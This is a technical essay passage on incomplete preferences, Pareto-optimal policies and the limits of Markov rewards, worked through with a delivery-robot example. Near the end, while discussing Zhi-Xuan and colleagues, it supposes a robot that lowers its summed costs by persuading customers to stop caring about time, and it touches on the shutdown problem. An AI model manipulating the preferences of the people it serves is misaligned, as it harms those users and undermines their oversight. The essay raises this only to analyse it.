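The second premise rests on the theorem that, when policies may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy of a finite MDP minimises a weighted sum of expected costs with positive weights. With two objectives, such as time and risk, each policy is a point on a graph of one against the other. Any point that beats a Pareto-optimal policy on both objectives lies in the quadrant below and to the left of that policy's point. The achievable set is convex and doesn't enter this quadrant, so a straight line through the policy's point can separate the two. The slope of the line is an exchange rate between time and risk, and so gives the weights. For some convex sets the line has to be horizontal or vertical, which gives one objective a weight of zero, but here the achievable set is a polytope, and its flat sides ensure that there is a line with positive weights.

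Every nondominated policy for Bob's garden therefore maximises some weighted sum, although one mostly achieves p₂ and another mostly achieves p₃. A robot following any one of them acts exactly like a robot with a single utility function, so one can reasonably ask what purpose the incomplete preference served.

The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist for each good policy, but it doesn't determine which policy to use. If the designer has to supply one utility function before the customer sees any results, the designer chooses the weights. If the designer computes several nondominated policies first, the customer can choose among them. Once a policy has been chosen, the robot's behaviour doesn't show who chose it.

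*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, 2021) argues for keeping objectives separate in learning systems. In a comment below the essay, a reader points out that any formula for combining the scores is itself a single objective. The reader makes two exceptions, since people can inspect separate scores and can change the formula while the system is running. Separate scores still need a common scale, and the essay lists calibration as an open problem because one objective may otherwise dominate the rest.

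### The same weights tomorrow

A utility function also commits the robot to the same exchange rate in its next task. An incomplete preference seems to allow more freedom, since a customer whose weights on time range from 0.4 to 0.6 could accept route C on Monday and route A on Tuesday. The totals tell against this:

| Monday | Tuesday | Total time | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 11 | 9 |
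| B | B | 10 | 8 |

Taking B twice is faster and safer than the robot's choices on Monday and Tuesday. Nobody tricked the robot. It chose worse overall because it accepted many extra minutes for each unit of safety it gained on Monday, then saved only a few minutes for each unit it gave up on Tuesday.

This follows from the theorem. The weighted cost of both days is the sum of each day's weighted cost, so a plan that minimises the total must minimise each day's cost at the same weights. If the customer cares about totals, a Pareto-optimal plan for many tasks therefore uses one exchange rate throughout.

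Thornley's rule reaches nearly the same result without anyone naming a weight. After C on Monday, it excludes A on Tuesday, because the two together are worse than taking B twice, a plan the robot passed up. It also excludes D, because the resulting totals of 13 and 7 are worse than taking B twice at every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The remaining routes, B and C, are the ones a customer with a weight between 0.4 and 3/7 might choose, so Monday's choice has in effect narrowed the interval. Wentworth's objection describes this case well.

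Chance can replace the second day. Imagine two sealed orders whose contents depend on a coin toss, with C⁺ standing for a slightly safer C:

| Coin | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | C⁺ |
| Tails | C | A⁺ |

Whichever way the coin lands, the customer can't compare the two routes. But the second order offers the same chances of slightly better versions of A and C. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue that the customer must therefore prefer the second order. They reject the view that the customer may pick either because neither can turn out worse than the other. A designer who represents the preference by a set of utility functions gets their answer automatically, because every function gives the second order a higher expected value.

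So when results add up over a series of tasks, incomplete preferences leave less freedom than they seem to. They leave more when nobody cares about the totals. For example, Monday's parcel might belong to one customer and Tuesday's to another, and a saving for one wouldn't compensate the other. The weights may also change for a good reason, such as an urgent delivery. A single utility function can handle that too, if it takes urgency as an input and someone has specified how much it matters.

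### Route D again

Without randomisation, Pareto-optimal policies and weighted sums are no longer equivalent, because route D is Pareto-optimal but no weighted sum selects it. Other utility functions can. For the customer who sets limits of 4 on time and 6 on risk, a function that gives 1 to routes within both limits and 0 to the others selects D. D can also remain nondominated under an incomplete preference, but only if the customer is very undecided. A has a lower weighted sum than D at every weight on time above 1/2, and B has a lower one at every weight below 2/3, so the customer's weights must extend below 1/2 and above 2/3. With the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, B is better than D at every weight.

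### Rankings that no reward reproduces

The function that selects D scores a whole trip. Standard planning and learning algorithms instead add up a Markov reward, a number assigned to each state and action regardless of what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed with such a reward.

One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. For the delivery robot, this could be a round trip with two junctions. At each junction it can take the north road or the south road, and both lead to the next junction. The customer wants one of each, so that both neighbourhoods get a visit. If the rewards for north and south are a and b at the first junction and c and d at the second, the four policies earn:

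| Policy | Reward | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| north, south | a + d | yes |
| south, north | b + c | yes |
| north, north | a + c | no |
| south, south | b + d | no |

The two acceptable policies together earn a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no choice of numbers can rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. The same problem arises with the instruction to always move in one direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

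Giving the robot a memory solves the round-trip problem. If the state at the second junction includes which road the robot took at the first, a reward of 1 for switching roads is enough. The automata for temporal goals add this kind of memory. Abel and colleagues exclude rewards that depend on the full history because the number of histories grows too quickly for learning, but a designer who knows which facts matter can add only those to the state.

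Abel and colleagues also show how to check whether a suitable reward exists. Their algorithm computes how often each acceptable policy visits each state, and does the same for every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. It then uses a linear program to search for rewards that make the acceptable policies equally good and better than these neighbours. The check takes polynomial time. In tests on small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, nearly every setting included some randomly drawn tasks with no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

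Their results also cover partial orders over policies and over runs. A reward counts as expressing a partial order if it respects every comparison in the order, and it may rank the remaining pairs in any way. Incomparable pairs therefore don't prevent a reward from expressing the order, but the reward doesn't record which pairs are incomparable.

### One number for several objectives

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when one reward function can replace several. They consider rules that rank all policies by their expected scores on the separate rewards. They prove that if a single Markov reward for the same MDP produces the same ranking as such a rule, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot reproduce any rule that isn't equivalent to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, such as a limit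 that every policy meets, this excludes strict priorities, maximising the lowest score, counting how many targets a policy meets, and maximising one score subject to a limit on another.

Maximising the lowest score makes a short example. A robot has one parcel of medicine and can take it to the clinic, take it to the school, or toss a fair coin:

| Policy | Clinic | School | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
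| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| School | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The customer who wants to be fair ranks the coin toss first. But under any reward function, the value of the coin toss is the average of the values of the other two options, so it can't be higher than both.

This is consistent with the theorem that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum, because with equal weights the coin toss ties with the other two for the highest value. The theorem concerns only which policies are optimal, whereas Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly. They require this because an algorithm rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to compare the imperfect ones it does find. They note that making any one deterministic memoryless policy optimal is trivial. A reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for any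 other action is enough.

Their requirement is stricter than a designer needs when the model is small enough to solve exactly. Strict priority for risk picks route C, and so does any weight on time below 3/7. In every finite MDP, a small enough weight on the lower-priority objective reproduces the lexicographic optimum. But the threshold depends on the map, so a weight that works in one city may fail in another. The stricter requirement matters more when a controller learns by trial and error or has to work in places its designer hasn't modelled.

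Markov rewards also cannot express some kinds of risk aversion. Someone might prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A utility equal to the square root of the total reward produces this preference, because the certain reward has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward has a total equal to the square root of the original total on every possible run. If each step's reward counts at least half as much as the previous step's, two reward functions that rank all runs the same way can differ only in their zero point and unit. A utility function over whole runs does not have this restriction, so the limit comes from using Markov rewards, not from expected utility.

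Their last class of tasks concerns what the robot could do, such as "never go anywhere you can't get back from". Boarding a ferry to an island is harmless on a map where the ferry runs both ways, but it breaks the rule on a map where the ferry only runs outwards. A designer can write a suitable reward for each map, but no single reward works on both. The safe and improving policies of Kulkarni and Fu follow an instruction of this kind, because they protect the goals that the robot could still be sure of achieving.

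Skalse and Abate also describe work by Pitis (2019), Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) and Bowling and colleagues (2022), who each add conditions to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to identify which preferences rewards can express. These results assume the completeness axiom, so they don't help a customer who rejects it.

### Expected utility as a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley and Petersen to argue that expected utility should not be the standard for rational agents. They think the replies to the money pump give reason to doubt decision-tree separability. They also object that many utility functions are too hard to maximise consistently, citing a 2022 result by Camara. Their other objection is that expected utility theory predicts little, since one can describe even an agent that does nothing as maximising some utility function.

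The objection about computation is weak for the controllers described so far. With a fixed weight vector, a finite MDP takes polynomial time to solve. Dropping the single utility function usually makes computation harder, as the results on permissive menus and minimax regret show.

Gustafsson's book answers a related worry, that nobody could form an opinion about every pair of options. Completeness requires only a procedure that would produce a ranking if needed, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This answers the complaint about limited memory, but it doesn't help a customer who has carefully compared routes A and C and still finds no ranking, because the procedure has already failed to produce one.

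Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' most useful argument for a designer is about controllers that take their preferences from a setting, such as an instruction or a weight. If such a controller adds up its scores across settings, it gains from changing the setting. For example, the delivery robot's lowest achievable weighted cost is 4.5 when the weight on time is 0.5, but only 1 when the customer cares only about risk. If the robot could influence its customers and minimised the sum of these costs over many days, it would do best by persuading them to stop caring about time.

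Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose preferences that are complete for any given sequence of settings and incomplete across different sequences. The robot would then find the best route for whatever weight the customer chose and have no preference about which weight that was. This extends Thornley's approach to the shutdown problem, and Thorstad's objection carries over, because the robot would also ignore settings in which everyone would be better off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into large systems. They also suggest two other possible remedies. The system could be uncertain about the right utility function, or it could never plan beyond its current task, as with a delivery robot that plans one trip at a time and so can't gain from tomorrow's weight.

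Their deepest objection is that expected utility theory takes preferences as given and offers no guidance on which ones are acceptable. That is true, but weight intervals, partial orders and rulebooks have the same limitation.

### The representations compared

The guarantees in the table hold only if the model of the environment is correct. The stated difficulty is for the general problem, and small cases can be easy to solve.

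| Representation | Input required | Guarantee given | Computational cost | Who makes the remaining choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight vector | An exact weight for each objective | Lowest expected weighted cost | Polynomial time | Whoever sets the weights |
| Weight intervals with a menu of actions | A lowest and a highest weight for each objective | Every permitted policy keeps its expected costs within set limits | NP-hard; a mixed-integer program | The operator or the robot, during the run |
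| Set of reward functions with minimax regret | Linear limits on the rewards | Smallest possible worst-case expected loss over the set | NP-hard | The designer, by choosing the criterion |
| Coverage set | The separate objectives | An optimal policy for every weight vector | One planning problem per policy; the list can be very long | The customer, by naming weights before departure |
| Partial order over temporal goals | Goals as formulas, a ranking and a stochastic order | No other policy is better under that order | The model grows with the number of goals; then one planning problem per weight vector | Whoever picks the weights or one of the computed policies |
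| Certain or possible improvement | A ranking of goals and the possible results of each action | An improvement with probability one, or with some chance, and no weakening | Polynomial time in the size of the model | The designer, by choosing how certain the improvement must be |
| Strict priorities | An order of importance | No loss on a higher objective for the sake of a lower one | One optimisation per level | Nobody, if the order is total |
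| Rulebook | Rules with violation scores and a partial ranking | No other trajectory considered is better under the rules | Depends on the planner; a total order allows one search | The developers, by completing the order |
| Learned belief over tasks | Demonstrations or answers, and a model of how people produce them | Best score under the learned belief | The model can grow exponentially with the number of formulas | The designer, by choosing the criterion |
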